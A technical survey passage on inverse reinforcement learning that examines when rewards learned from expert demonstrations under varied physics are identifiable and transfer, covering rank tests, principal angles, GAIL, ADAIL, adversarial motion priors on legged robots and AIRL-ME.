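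A constant shift in the reward always remains in the intersection. If Φ equals k in every state, its average over next states is k under any dynamics, and the reward changes by −(1 − γ)k everywhere. Adding more experts therefore cannot reveal whether the reward at every step is 1 higher than the learner thinks. This is harmless unless the simulator ends an episode early, for instance when the robot falls over, and gives no reward afterwards. A constant bonus then rewards the agent for keeping the episode going.

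In the two-exit example, the reward has four numbers, one for each action at the start and one for each exit. An expert under one dynamics reveals only the log-odds between the two starting actions, which leaves three degrees of freedom. Adding an expert under a second dynamics leaves two, a constant added to every reward and an equal bonus for both starting actions. The bonus doesn't affect the expert's behavior unless the agent can return to the start.

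### Rank conditions

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch call two environments "value-distinguishing" if the equation above forces Φ₁ or Φ₂ to be constant. They prove that experts in two such environments determine the reward up to a constant, even if the true reward depends on the action. The definition is hard to check directly because it concerns every possible pair of functions.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test that a computer can run. The test uses a matrix built from the transition probabilities and discount factors, with one row for each state-action pair and two columns for each state, one per environment. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, that is, 2|S| − 1 independent equations. This is one less than the number of unknown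 state values, 2|S|, because the constant stays undetermined. With three environments, the corresponding matrix must have rank 3|S| − 1.

Rolland and colleagues generated random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 in all 100 trials. They also tried a grid of 100 squares where a move sometimes sent the agent to a random neighbouring square. Experts at two noise levels, 0.2 and 0.4, were enough to recover an action-dependent reward up to a constant, which is impossible with a single environment unless further assumptions are made. Two environments can therefore be enough in principle, but real physical parameters change the transitions in a much more orderly way than a random redraw does. Passing the rank test with random matrices is little evidence that two settings of friction would pass it.

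Rolland and colleagues prove that no set of environments can identify the reward if part of the state, such as the wind, evolves independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. Adding a bonus for windy days to the reward would not change the expert's behavior in any of these environments, because the expert's actions cannot affect the wind.

### When partial identification is enough

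The windy-day bonus is also harmless if the agent can't influence the wind in the target environment either. A reward can therefore transfer without being fully identified. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that fits two experts works in a third environment if and only if adding an expert from that environment would not narrow the reward down further. In terms of subspaces, any ambiguity the first two experts leave must be shaping under the third dynamics.

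The two-exit example, for instance, fails the rank test because its matrix has rank 4 and the test requires 5, but the reward still transfers to every value of x.

Rolland and colleagues found the same pattern in larger problems. In a windy grid with 400 states, demonstrations from four experts who faced different wind distributions were enough to train an optimal policy for other wind distributions, even though the reward remained unidentified. They also modelled a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates randomly. The matrix had rank 552, short of the 799 required for full identification. Yet two experts, facing fluctuations of size 0.02 and 0.04, were enough to predict behaviour at size 0.6, far outside the range of the demonstrations. The distance between parameter values can therefore be a poor guide to whether a reward will transfer.

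### How different do the dynamics need to be?

A rank test gives a yes or no answer and assumes the learner knows the experts' exact action probabilities. A real learner estimates them from a limited number of demonstrations, so two environments can pass the test and still be nearly useless.

If the second expert in the two-exit example demonstrates at x = 0.9 instead of x = −1, the equations become d + v = 1.8 and d + 0.9v = 1.62. The solution is still d = 0, v = 1.8, but the learner gets v by dividing the difference between the two log-odds by 0.1, which multiplies any error in that difference by ten. With 100 demonstrations in each environment, the typical error in v is about 3.9, more than twice v, so the learner can't reliably identify the better exit. With x = 1 and x = −1, the typical error is 0.20. Matching that accuracy at x = 1 and x = 0.9 would take about 375 times as many demonstrations.

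*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a more extreme example with two states, one with a reward of 1 per step and the other with no reward. In the first environment, the agent lands in the zero-reward state 75% of the time whatever it does. In the second, it lands there 25% of the time, except that one action in one state raises this probability by a small amount β. The rank test passes for any β above zero. But the agents have almost no control over where they go, so both experts act almost at random, and a reward with the sign reversed explains their behavior almost perfectly. In a third environment, an agent in the rewarding state can choose to stay or leave. There, a softmax agent trained on the reversed reward leaves 64% of the time, compared with 34% for one trained on the true reward.

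### Principal angles

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how different two environments are for this purpose using the angles between their subspaces of shaping changes. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. It is always zero because both subspaces contain the constants. The second principal angle is the smallest angle that remains after setting aside the constant direction they share. For two ordinary planes that meet in a line, it is the angle at which they cross.

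If the second angle is zero, the subspaces share another direction and the rank test fails. If it is small but not zero, some false reward nearly fits both experts.

The rewards that nearly fit one expert can be pictured as a long strip, and with two experts the learned reward can be anywhere their strips overlap. Strips that cross at right angles overlap in a small square, but nearly parallel strips overlap in a long, thin diamond, so the learned reward can be far from the true one.

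Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour turn this into a bound. Suppose both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward. Then an agent trained on that reward under any dynamics at all loses at most

ε = ε̂ / (η·σ·sin²(θ₂/2))

compared with an agent trained on the true reward, where θ₂ is the second principal angle. The constants η and σ depend on the task and on how random the expert's choices are. At 90° the sine term multiplies the fitting error by 2. At 10° it multiplies it by about 130, and at 1° by about 13,000.

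In the two-exit example, the angle is 12.7° between x = 1 and x = −1, and 0.7° between x = 1 and x = 0.9, which makes the bound about 330 times weaker for the second pair. (Strictly, these are third principal angles. The second is zero because of the undetermined bonus at the start.)

A larger angle doesn't always mean better estimates, though. The dynamics x = 1 and x = 0 are 84° apart, but with 100 demonstrations in each, the typical error in v is 0.35, compared with 0.20 for x = 1 and x = −1. The angle gives equal weight to a unit of reward for a starting action, which the agent collects once, and a unit at an exit, which it collects on every later step.

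The bound is also far too loose to use as a numerical guarantee. For a softmax expert with a discount factor of 0.9, a temperature of 1 and rewards of up to 1, the constants include a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe the worst case. The bound is useful for showing how the result depends on the angle, which their experiments support. They placed two experts in a six-by-six grid, one with a north wind and one with an east wind, and varied the wind's strength. Stronger winds increased the second principal angle. The learned rewards were then closer to the true reward and transferred better, both to a south wind and to a grid where each action moved the agent in a different direction from before.

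They also prove a bound for a single expert, which depends on the largest principal angle between the source and target dynamics. If this angle is small, the two subspaces nearly coincide, so any ambiguity the expert leaves is almost harmless in the target. A designer therefore wants training dynamics that differ from each other, but a target that resembles at least one of them.

### Which parameters are worth varying?

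Varying a parameter that barely changes the transitions adds little. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the sine of every principal angle is at most a constant times the change in the transition probabilities. Air density, for example, would hardly affect how a puck slides across a table, so a thousand demonstrations at different air densities would give nearly identical equations, and the learner would again be dividing by tiny differences.

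A large change can be just as uninformative if it is the same for every state and action. In the example with the reversed reward, moving the chance of the worthless state from 75% to 25% shifts the consequences of every action equally, so the two subspaces are identical when β is zero. Changes are informative when they alter what one action achieves compared with another, as reversing the exits does.

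Different dynamics can also bring the expert to places it would not otherwise visit. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe an expert that walks to the nearest of three goals in a maze. If the walls never move, the expert keeps going to the same goal and the learner never finds out about the other two.

Villin and colleagues gave each method 100 demonstrations, either all from one environment or spread evenly over ten. The environments were random, with 20 states and 5 actions, and each learned reward was scored by its worst loss across 1,000 unseen environments. When the ten training environments were all about equally different, the loss fell from 0.18 with one environment to 0.03 with ten. When some of the ten were near-duplicates and others were isolated, it fell only from 0.24 to 0.20. When all ten had the same subspace, using several had no advantage on the training environments. The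 main argument for choosing the dynamics actively is that, when some environments are near-duplicates, spreading the demonstrations evenly wastes many of them.

### What the argument requires

The expert must be close to optimal in every environment, including unfamiliar ones. Suppose a person has practised at x = 1 and, out of habit, still chooses action a 40% of the time at x = −1, instead of 14%. The learner then solves d + v = 1.8 and d − v = −0.41, and gets d = 0.70 and v = 1.10. It treats the habit as a preference, so at x = 0 it predicts that the expert will choose a 67% of the time instead of 50%. More demonstrations don't help, because the person keeps making the same mistake. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend their guarantees to imperfect experts by adding an error term, but that term doesn't shrink with more data. The problem is serious for human demonstrators, who may need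 hours to adjust to a heavier tool or a looser joint.

The argument also relies on the expert sometimes choosing the worse action, at a known rate. An expert who always picks the better action would choose a at x = 1 and b at x = −1, which shows only that v is larger than the absolute value of d. Trying more values of x would show where the expert switches, which gives the ratio of d to v but not the size of either. The ratio is enough for an agent that simply maximizes reward, but finding it takes more environments.

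The learner must know, or at least be able to simulate, each environment's dynamics to work out what a candidate reward predicts there. It must also know which demonstrations came from which environment. If it received pooled, unlabeled demonstrations from x = 1 and x = −1, it would see an expert choosing *a* half the time and lose most of the information about the exits.

The rank test can mislead when the dynamics are estimated, because small errors can make two identical environments look different. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter version, which passes only if the matrix's second-smallest singular value exceeds a threshold proportional to the error in the transition probabilities. This singular value measures how close the matrix is to failing the rank test.

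Even with perfect simulators, the amount of data needed can be a problem. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations from each expert in their experiments on a grid of only 36 squares. In their analysis, halving the fitting error takes about four times as many demonstrations. Villin and colleagues prove a better rate, with transfer loss falling roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. Their result assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and it covers only the parts of the reward that the available environments can reveal.

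Finally, the true reward must be the same function in every environment. If a person pushes a heavy puck gently because it might damage the table, the two equations contain different values of d, and solving them together gives the wrong answer. The learned reward also shouldn't take mass or friction as an input, because it could then differ between environments, and the second expert's behavior would no longer rule out rewards that fit the first's.

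### Randomizing only the learner's simulator

Each equation in this argument comes from watching an expert. Suppose the demonstrations all come from x = 1, and the learner practises at values of x drawn at random between −1 and 1. The expert's choices still give only one equation, d + v = 1.8. The learner can calculate how an agent would behave at x = −1 under each candidate reward, but it has no demonstrations there to show which prediction is right.

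Collecting more demonstrations under the same dynamics doesn't help either, because Villin and colleagues show that they inform only the parts of the reward that are identifiable under those dynamics. Randomizing the learner's simulator can still change which of the rewards that fit the demonstrations an adversarial algorithm learns, because it changes the data that the discriminator compares with the expert's. If the algorithm then learns the true reward, this is a result of the training process, since a false reward would have fitted the demonstrations equally well.

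## What happens when demonstrations come from one dynamics and only the learner's are randomized?

When only the learner's simulator varies, the demonstrations aren't enough to determine the right reward. The learned reward then depends on which differences between the expert and the learner are easiest for the discriminator to use, and these are sometimes differences in physics.

### The physics-recognition shortcut

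With randomization, the learner's data come from many simulators. The best response for a GAIL discriminator is then

D*(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) / (ρ_E(s,a) + ρ̄(s,a)),

where ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure and ρ̄ is the learner's, averaged over the random parameters c.

Suppose the learner has mastered the task at every friction from 0 to 4, drawn uniformly, and the expert worked at friction 1. Suppose the discriminator can infer the friction from a state-action pair to within 0.1, perhaps from how fast a foot is sliding. All of the expert's data then fall between 0.9 and 1.1, along with 5% of the learner's. The discriminator's output D is about 1/(1 + 0.05), or 0.95, for pairs in that range and 0 elsewhere. With the conversion −log(1 − D), the learner receives about 3.0 per step in episodes with friction in that range and nothing in the others. It can't change the friction, so its actions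 don't affect its reward within an episode, and it has nothing to learn from.

The problem is arguably worse when the physics affects something the learner can control, such as its posture. Lu and Tompson vary the horizontal component of gravity, which is much like putting the robot on a slope. A robot has to lean forward to run uphill, but the expert ran upright on level ground. A discriminator that associates an upright body with the expert will reward the learner for staying upright on the slope, even if this slows it down or makes it fall.

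Terrain can cause the same conflict. In *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026), a four-legged robot had to cross obstacles while a discriminator compared its movements with recordings from flat ground. The discriminator favoured flat-ground movements even where the obstacles required different ones. The resulting policies followed commands poorly, depended too much on the recorded motions or lost any coherent gait. The experiment also used hand-written rewards for style, so the discriminator wasn't the only cause.

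Classical imitation learning theory assumes that the expert and the learner share the same dynamics (*Learning When to Stop*, 2026), so it does not cover this case. In their survey *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations*, Li, Hutter and Krause (2025) describe discriminator saturation, in which the discriminator classifies everything correctly, its gradients fall to almost zero, and the policy gets no useful feedback. They consider it a particular problem on rough terrain and in manipulation. Randomizing only the learner's physics gives the discriminator another way to tell the learner from the expert, so it should make saturation more likely.

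A similar shortcut can come from the limits on the robot's actions. Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, used GAIL to train a robot to play the tabletop game Klask. The expert's speed commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, while the learner could command 1.0 and did so on 99.65% of steps. The discriminator preferred positions close to the ball, but only barely, with outputs between 0.50 and 0.52. Sohm and colleagues suggest that it may have separated the two sides by the size of their actions alone. Their other numbers count against this, though, because a discriminator that did so would be right almost every time, and theirs was right only 55–60% of the time. (They froze it whenever its accuracy on the learner's data passed 75%, which may have held it back.)

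### Demonstrations that no policy can reproduce

Even if the discriminator ignores the dynamics and compares only the states and actions that the learner and expert visit, the learner may be unable to match the expert. How often an agent enters a state depends on how often it takes actions that lead there, so an achievable occupancy measure must be consistent with the dynamics in force. The expert's occupancy measure is consistent with the source dynamics, but there may be no policy that produces it under other dynamics.

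In the two-exit example, the expert at x = 1 chooses action a 86% of the time and reaches exit B 86% of the time. At x = 0, each action leads to B half the time, so no policy can match that rate. At x = −1, action a leads to exit A, so the learner can copy the expert's actions or reach the expert's exit, but not both.

Kang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Dynamics Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Hetero-Domain*, used a maze where a point has to go around a wall to reach a goal. They ran AIRL in a learner's simulator with fixed dynamics and a longer wall than the expert's, so the learner couldn't cut the corner where the expert had. The agent trained on the resulting reward lingered near the corner, where that reward was highest, instead of going on to the goal.

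Some remedies don't involve randomization. Kang and colleagues correct the discriminator's score with the log ratio of each transition's probability under the two dynamics. They estimate this ratio with two classifiers and a few trials in the source environment. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes methods that score how feasible each demonstration is for the learner, or discard those the learner can't follow.

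### How ADAIL tries to remove the physics

ADAIL, Lu and Tompson's method, keeps the randomization and tries to hide the physics from the discriminator. Each round of training has six steps.

1. Draw parameters c from the chosen range and build a simulator with them.
2. Run the policy π(a|s,c) in it. The policy receives the true c as an extra input, so it can act differently on a slippery floor and a rough one.
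3. Train the discriminator to separate the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's.
4. Train a second output of the discriminator, or head, to predict c from the learner's pairs, while training the features that the two heads share to make this prediction harder.
5. Train a separate network, the dynamics posterior, to estimate c from a state, an action and the next state.
6. Improve the policy on the reward −log(1 − D).

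When the trained policy runs in a new environment, the dynamics posterior estimates c from a few transitions and passes the estimate to the policy.

The fourth step relies on a gradient reversal layer, a device from image recognition. It sits between the shared features and the second head. It leaves the features unchanged on their way forward, but it flips the sign of the training signal on its way back. If w stands for the weights that produce the shared features, L_D for the loss on telling expert from learner and L_R for the loss on predicting c, the combined effect is

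w ← w − η(∂L_D/∂w − λ ∂L_R/∂w),

where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the reversal. The minus sign in front of λ means that w moves in the direction that makes predictions of c worse. The second head keeps trying to recover c, and the features keep changing to stop it. If the features win, the first head has to judge behaviour without knowing the physics.

All of this requires knowing c during training, which is easy in a simulator if the designer knows which parameters matter. When the designer doesn't, Lu and Tompson propose a variant that learns its own code for the dynamics. One network compresses a transition into a code, and another predicts the next state from the code, the current state and the action. They tried this variant only on the half-cheetah with varying friction, as a proof of concept.

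### What the experiments found

Lu and Tompson tested ADAIL on four simulated tasks, including CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and Hopper, where it controls a one-legged robot.

| Task | Randomized parameters | Source dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | force −1 to 1 | force 1 |
| Hopper | horizontal gravity −1 to 1, friction 1.5 to 2.5 | gravity 0, friction 2 |
| HalfCheetah | horizontal gravity −3 to 3, friction 0 to 2 | gravity 0, friction 0.5 |
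| Ant | horizontal gravity −5 to 5, friction 0 to 4 | gravity 0, friction 1 |

In CartPole, a negative force reverses the actions, so a push to the left moves the cart right. This is close to moving from x = 1 to x = −1 in the two-exit example. Plain GAIL with randomized dynamics failed whenever the force was negative, while ADAIL performed equally well with negative and positive forces. When Lu and Tompson fed ADAIL's policy random values of c instead of estimates, the policy failed across the whole range.

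This result shows that the policy needs information about the force, but it provides little evidence about the discriminator. The GAIL policy's only inputs are the current position and speed of the cart and pole, which don't indicate the direction of the force. No policy with only those inputs can balance the pole under both force directions, however good its reward.

ADAIL's success is also easier to achieve than it looks. The reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, and a CartPole episode ends when the pole falls. Even a discriminator that outputs 0.5 for every input would give a reward of 0.69 per step, so the agent would maximize its total reward by doing exactly what the task requires, keeping the pole up as long as possible.

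The half-cheetah is a better test, because its episodes don't normally end when it falls. GAIL with randomization worked under some of the new dynamics but fell short of the expert even under the source dynamics. ADAIL matched the expert under the source dynamics and did even better where the physics made running easier, at a friction of about 1.2 and a horizontal gravity of about 2. But ADAIL differs from GAIL in both the policy's inputs and the discriminator, so this comparison can't show which change helped.

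Lu and Tompson tested gradient reversal by itself only on the hopper, where they added it to GAIL with randomization and changed nothing else. The return rose 14%, from 2,160 ± 612 to 2,454 ± 431. The two ranges overlap between 2,023 and 2,772, which is most of both. Lu and Tompson don't state whether the ± covers repeated training runs, episodes or different dynamics. If it covers different dynamics, the smaller spread is also a good sign, because the policy performs more evenly across them. If it covers a handful of training runs, the difference in return could easily be chance. The hopper also has the narrowest range of friction of the three robots, so the shortcut could do less harm there.

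### What else gradient reversal can erase

Lu and Tompson assume that the features that reveal behaviour and those that reveal physics are only "loosely coupled". This is doubtful for running robots. A robot can't run as fast on a slippery floor as on one with good grip, so its speed helps to predict the friction. Speed also mostly determines how good a run is, so removing everything that predicts friction from the discriminator's features would also remove much of the information about how well the robot is running.

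Which features are predictive also depends on the learner's current behavior, and this can trap the learner. Suppose that in the two-exit example x is either 1 or −1 with equal probability, the policy observes x, and the erasure is complete. A learner that already heads for exit B under both dynamics uses action a at x = 1 and b at x = −1. Since x can be inferred from its action but not from its exit, gradient reversal hides the actions and leaves the discriminator to judge by exits, as the designer wants.

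But a learner that has so far copied the expert's action under both dynamics ends up at B when x = 1 and at A when x = −1. Now only the exit reveals x. Gradient reversal hides the exits, so the discriminator can compare only actions. The learner's actions already match the expert's, so it gets no training signal to change. Both outcomes are stable. In practice, training never erases information completely, so a learner could leave this outcome, but gradient reversal would make that harder.

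The fourth step has another gap because it trains the second head only on the learner's data. This pushes the features to hide differences among the simulators the learner has tried. But if all of those simulators differ from the place where the expert was recorded, for example because they lack a real robot's sensor noise, that difference gives the second head nothing to predict, and the discriminator can keep using it.

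### A good policy can come with a bad reward

Lu and Tompson evaluate only ADAIL's policies, so their results don't show whether its discriminator would pass the re-optimization test. The two-exit example suggests that passing may depend little on how good the policy is.

The table gives the result of adversarial training when the demonstrations come from x = 1 and the learner trains equally often at x = 1 and x = −1. The training method is GAIL without its bonus for randomness, run until neither the policy nor the discriminator can improve. The last column shows what a new softmax agent does at x = −1 when trained on the frozen reward −log(1 − D).

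| Training set-up | Policy chooses a at x = 1 | Policy chooses a at x = −1 | New agent chooses a at x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, for comparison | 86% | 14% | 14% |
| Policy can't see x | 86% | 86% | under 1% |
| Policy sees x | 100% | 31% | 50% |
| Policy sees x, discriminator can't see the starting action | 86% | 14% | 50% |

The policy that can't see x reaches B half the time whatever it does, so it learns to copy the expert's actions, and at x = −1 it usually goes to the worthless exit. The reward learned alongside it still transfers well. Because the learner never matches how often the expert reaches each exit, the discriminator keeps rewarding B, and a new agent trained on that reward at x = −1 goes to B almost every time.

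A policy that sees x does much better. At x = −1, however, it cannot match both the expert's action and the expert's exit, so it mixes the two. It does this only if the two options are equally good under the reward, so a new agent trained on the same reward is indifferent between them.

The last row shows the best case for gradient reversal, in which the policy is perfect. The discriminator can then no longer distinguish the learner from the expert, so it outputs 0.5 everywhere and the new agent gets no guidance. This is an old weakness of GAIL that gradient reversal does not fix.

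The good reward in the second row doesn't show that randomization works either, because the algorithm would have returned the same reward for an expert who simply liked action a. Randomizing the learner's simulator biases the algorithm toward explaining the demonstrations by their outcomes. That explanation is a guess, though it may be a sensible one for many robot tasks.

### Adversarial motion rewards on real robots

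Builders of legged robots routinely use this arrangement, though for a different purpose. Their usual tool is the adversarial motion prior (AMP), which Xue Bin Peng and colleagues introduced in 2021. A discriminator compares short stretches of the robot's movement with recorded motion, often from humans, and rewards the robot for matching its style. The designer writes the task reward by hand, such as a reward for moving at the commanded speed. Because the task reward isn't learned, randomization can't corrupt the definition of the task.

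Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Push the Limit*, trained a 1.8-metre humanoid this way, with 80% of the weight on hand-written rewards and 20% on the style reward. They randomized friction, the actuators, the mass of the robot's base and its centre of mass. The policy then ran 100 metres on the real robot, without further training, at an average of 7.14 metres per second. Huang and colleagues also had to keep the style reward from going negative, because otherwise the policy learned to end episodes early to avoid the penalty, which is the reverse of the CartPole effect.

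Li, Vlastelica and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations*, went further and left out the hand-written task reward. In WASABI, their method, the discriminator supplies the goal, and the other reward terms only keep the motion stable and discourage falls. The demonstrator carried Solo 8, a small four-legged robot, through a motion such as a backflip, so the source dynamics included a human arm that the learner would never have. During training, Li and colleagues changed the mass of the robot's base by a random amount between −0.5 and 1.0 (presumably kilograms). They also pushed the robot every 15 seconds by resetting its horizontal velocity at random. Episodes lasted at most 20 seconds, so each included no more than one push.

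A discriminator should easily tell a carried robot from one that is moving by itself. WASABI addresses this in two ways. It shows the discriminator only the motion of the robot's body (its velocities, tilt and height), not its joints or actions. It also uses a Wasserstein loss, which trains the discriminator to produce an unbounded score instead of a yes-or-no classification, so a bad attempt can still score higher than a terrible one. AMP's original least-squares version cuts the reward off at zero, so all attempts below that point get the same reward.

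The choice of loss mattered most for the hardest motions. On the backflip, WASABI's distance from the demonstration was 477, compared with 814 for the least-squares version and 878 for a robot that stood still. On an easier wave-like gait, the least-squares version was slightly better, at 231 compared with 247. Hiding the joints from the discriminator sometimes helped. When Li and colleagues used simulated demonstrations and scored the backflip with a hand-written reward, WASABI got 0.36 with body motion alone and 0.28 with the full configuration. They suggest that giving the discriminator less information may keep it from becoming too strong. The backflip policy worked on the real robot, with a distance of 504.

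Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Booster Lab*, try to bring the expert's and learner's movements closer together. They train a simulated humanoid to track recorded human motions and use its stable attempts as expert data, so the discriminator's expert examples are movements the robot can make. They also start most training episodes from a frame of the expert data, which keeps the learner's movements near the expert's and stabilizes training. They randomize friction, joint stiffness and damping, trunk mass and terrain, and add random pushes. With the resulting policy, a real Booster T1 walked, ran and stayed upright when a 10-kilogram ball hit it.

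These robots are good evidence that a policy can still learn a useful style from a discriminator while masses and friction vary. They are much weaker evidence that the learned rewards transfer, because only the finished policy runs on the robot.

### Few experiments switch the randomization off

The randomization's contribution is harder to measure. Huang and colleagues removed several parts of their system to test them, but every policy they compared used the same randomization. Chen and colleagues varied the expert data in their comparison. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) credits randomization for the transfer of an AMP-trained humanoid to hardware, but that success doesn't show what would have happened without it.

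*Leveraging Adaptive Group Negotiation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (2026) includes an experiment that removed randomization from AMP training for a simulated humanoid learning to carry objects. Without randomization, training settled early on a poor solution that generalized badly, and with it the humanoid earned consistently higher task rewards. However, the experiment randomized the object's orientation, alignment with the humanoid and distance from it, not masses or friction, so it supports varying the starting positions more than randomizing the dynamics.

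For physical parameters, the clearest recent comparison is of policies, not learned rewards. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained and tested in simulation without randomization or noise survived 95% of runs, about the same as two policies trained with them (91% and 94%). On the real bicycle, however, policies trained without randomization vibrated violently and fell at once. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found that randomizing over a narrow range often helped ordinary reinforcement learning, but that widening the range could undo some of the gain.

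Even an AMP experiment that switched off randomized masses and friction would not isolate the discriminator's effect, because the policy would practise under fewer conditions and the discriminator would train on less varied data. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could train the policy under randomized dynamics but train the discriminator only on the episodes that used the default physics.

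## How is one reward trained when each dynamics has its own demonstrations?

Demonstrations under several dynamics can contain enough information to separate the reward from the physics, but a training algorithm can discard it. Whether it does depends on which expert and learner data each discriminator compares, and on which parts of the discriminators are shared across environments.

### One discriminator for all the data

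Suppose experts demonstrate in several environments. The simplest way to use their data is to pool it and train one AIRL discriminator:

D(s,a) = exp g(s,a) / (exp g(s,a) + π(a|s)).

Here π(a|s) is how often the learner takes action a in state s, averaged over all its data. The best discriminator outputs the experts' share of the data at each state-action pair. Setting D equal to that share gives

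g(s,a) = log π̄_E(a|s) + log [μ̄_E(s)/μ̄_π(s)],

where μ̄_E(s) and μ̄_π(s) are how often the experts and the learner visit state s. The average policy π̄_E counts each expert i in proportion to its own visits to the state:

π̄_E(a|s) = Σᵢ μᵢ(s)πᵢ(a|s) / Σᵢ μᵢ(s).

If training succeeds and the learner's data match the experts', the second term of g is log 1, which is zero, so the learned "reward" is the log of the experts' average action probabilities.

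With one environment, this is the log π_E that Fu and colleagues derived, which describes how one expert behaves, but with several environments the average may not match any expert's behavior. In the two-exit example, the expert chooses action a 86% of the time at x = 1 and 14% at x = −1. With equal numbers of demonstrations from each, the average is 50%, so g is −0.69 for both actions and 0 at both exits. A new agent trained on g has no reason to prefer either exit. An expert who wanted exit A instead would produce the same g.

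The result also depends on the mix of demonstrations. If three quarters of them come from x = 1, the average rises to 68%, and a new agent chooses action a that often under any dynamics. The expert's goal hasn't changed, so a method that recovered the reward would give the same answer for both mixes.

A learner that can't observe x can't match the experts. Whatever it does, it reaches each exit half the time on average, while the experts reach B 86% of the time. The second term of g is then 0.54 at B and −1.26 at A. A new agent trained on g almost always goes to B, which is the right exit, but the difference in reward between the exits is 1.8 per step instead of 0.2. The useful signal also exists only because the learner fails to match the experts, so it disappears if the learner can observe x and match them.

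### AIRL-ME

Kleine Buening and colleagues keep the environments apart. Their extension of AIRL, called AIRL-ME (for "multiple environments"), has a separate policy πᵢ and a separate discriminator for each environment:

Dᵢ(s,a,s') = exp fᵢ(s,s') / (exp fᵢ(s,s') + πᵢ(a|s)),

fᵢ(s,s') = g(s) + γhᵢ(s') − hᵢ(s).

Every discriminator uses the same reward network g, but each environment has its own shaping term hᵢ. After collecting the demonstrations, the algorithm repeats four steps.

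1. Run each policy πᵢ in its own environment and record what it does.
2. Train each discriminator Dᵢ for a few steps to separate that environment's expert data from that environment's learner data. Every environment's errors adjust g, but only environment i's errors adjust hᵢ.
3. Compute a reward for each policy from its own discriminator, log Dᵢ − log(1 − Dᵢ).
4. Improve each policy by one step of reinforcement learning on that reward.

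At the end, the user keeps g and discards the rest.

Each comparison between expert and policy behavior takes place within one environment, so the discriminator can't tell them apart by recognizing the physics. The shared g must also help explain all the experts. The aim is to find the reward that makes all the demonstrations most likely, with the likelihood of each computed under the dynamics that produced it.

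The shaping terms have to differ because, under deterministic dynamics, AIRL's h converges to the expert's value function, which depends on the dynamics. The basic two-exit example doesn't show this because each exit has the same value at every x. Suppose instead that x = 1 in two environments, but the second has a slippery floor, so an agent that reaches exit B collects 0.2 once and then slides to exit A, where it stays. The reward at B is still 0.2 per step, but B's value falls from 2 to 0.2. The expert heads for B only 54% of the time on the slippery floor, compared with 86% on the firm one.

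Set the reward and value at A to 0 throughout. The expert has only one action at B, so the score there must be 0. This requires g(B) = 0.1h(B) on the firm floor and g(B) = h(B) on the slippery one. With separate shaping terms, h(B) can be 2 on the firm floor and 0.2 on the slippery one, so g(B) = 0.2 fits both experts. With a shared h, no value of g(B) works. If h(B) is 2, g(B) must be 0.2 on the firm floor and 2 on the slippery one. If h(B) is 0.2, g(B) must be 0.02 and 0.2, respectively.

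The shared discriminator can only learn a compromise, and g captures part of the difference in physics. If the compromise raised g(B) above 0.5, a new agent on the firm floor would choose B over a third exit whose true reward is 0.5 per step.

### Does the shared reward have to be state-only?

Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict g to the state because the meaning of an action changes with the dynamics, so they think a common reward shouldn't depend on the action. This is sensible when the expert cares only about an action's consequences. It is less convincing when the expert also cares about the action itself, such as how much energy it uses, because a motor command may use the same amount of energy on ice and on carpet.

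In principle, AIRL-ME's arrangement could learn such a cost. Suppose g depends on the action in the original two-exit example, with demonstrations at x = 1 and x = −1. The exits behave identically at both values of x, so requiring a score of 0 at the exits fixes the same difference between h(B) and h(A) in both environments. The discriminators must then satisfy the two equations that identified the reward from two experts earlier, d + v = 1.8 and d − v = −1.8, so they recover the true reward.

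The separate shaping terms can therefore make a state-only reward easier to fit and, if the dynamics are deterministic and differ enough, remove the need for the state-only restriction. But Kleine Buening and colleagues didn't test an action-dependent reward, which could move back towards log π_E if the environments are few or similar. Random transitions also cause the same problem as in ordinary AIRL.

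### The cost of separate policies

AIRL-ME takes a lot of computation because the number of policies grows with the number of environments. It can also be unstable. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that inference with AIRL and other maximum-entropy methods varied, and that taking several demonstrations from each environment helped. They averaged the reward over the last ten rounds of training instead of using only the final one. The networks for g and each hᵢ had two layers of 32 units.

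Separate policies are also awkward for dynamics randomization in its usual form, where the simulator draws new parameters c for every episode. Villin and colleagues suggest using policies that take the dynamics as an input. A version of AIRL-ME built this way would use one policy π(a|s,c) and one shaping term h(s,c), but g would not depend on c. It would still need an expert who could demonstrate at the sampled values of c.

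Villin and colleagues' own method doesn't use a discriminator. For each environment, it computes how well the best softmax agent would do under a candidate reward and subtracts how well the expert's demonstrations do under the same reward. It then searches for the one reward that minimises the sum of these gaps. It uses the dynamics to compute the values that AIRL-ME has to learn through its shaping terms. The method also ignores any part of the reward that can't be identified from a given environment, so that chance variation in the demonstrations doesn't affect it. This makes the training easier to analyse, but each environment still needs its own optimal policy, and the experiments cover only small worlds where that policy can be computed exactly.

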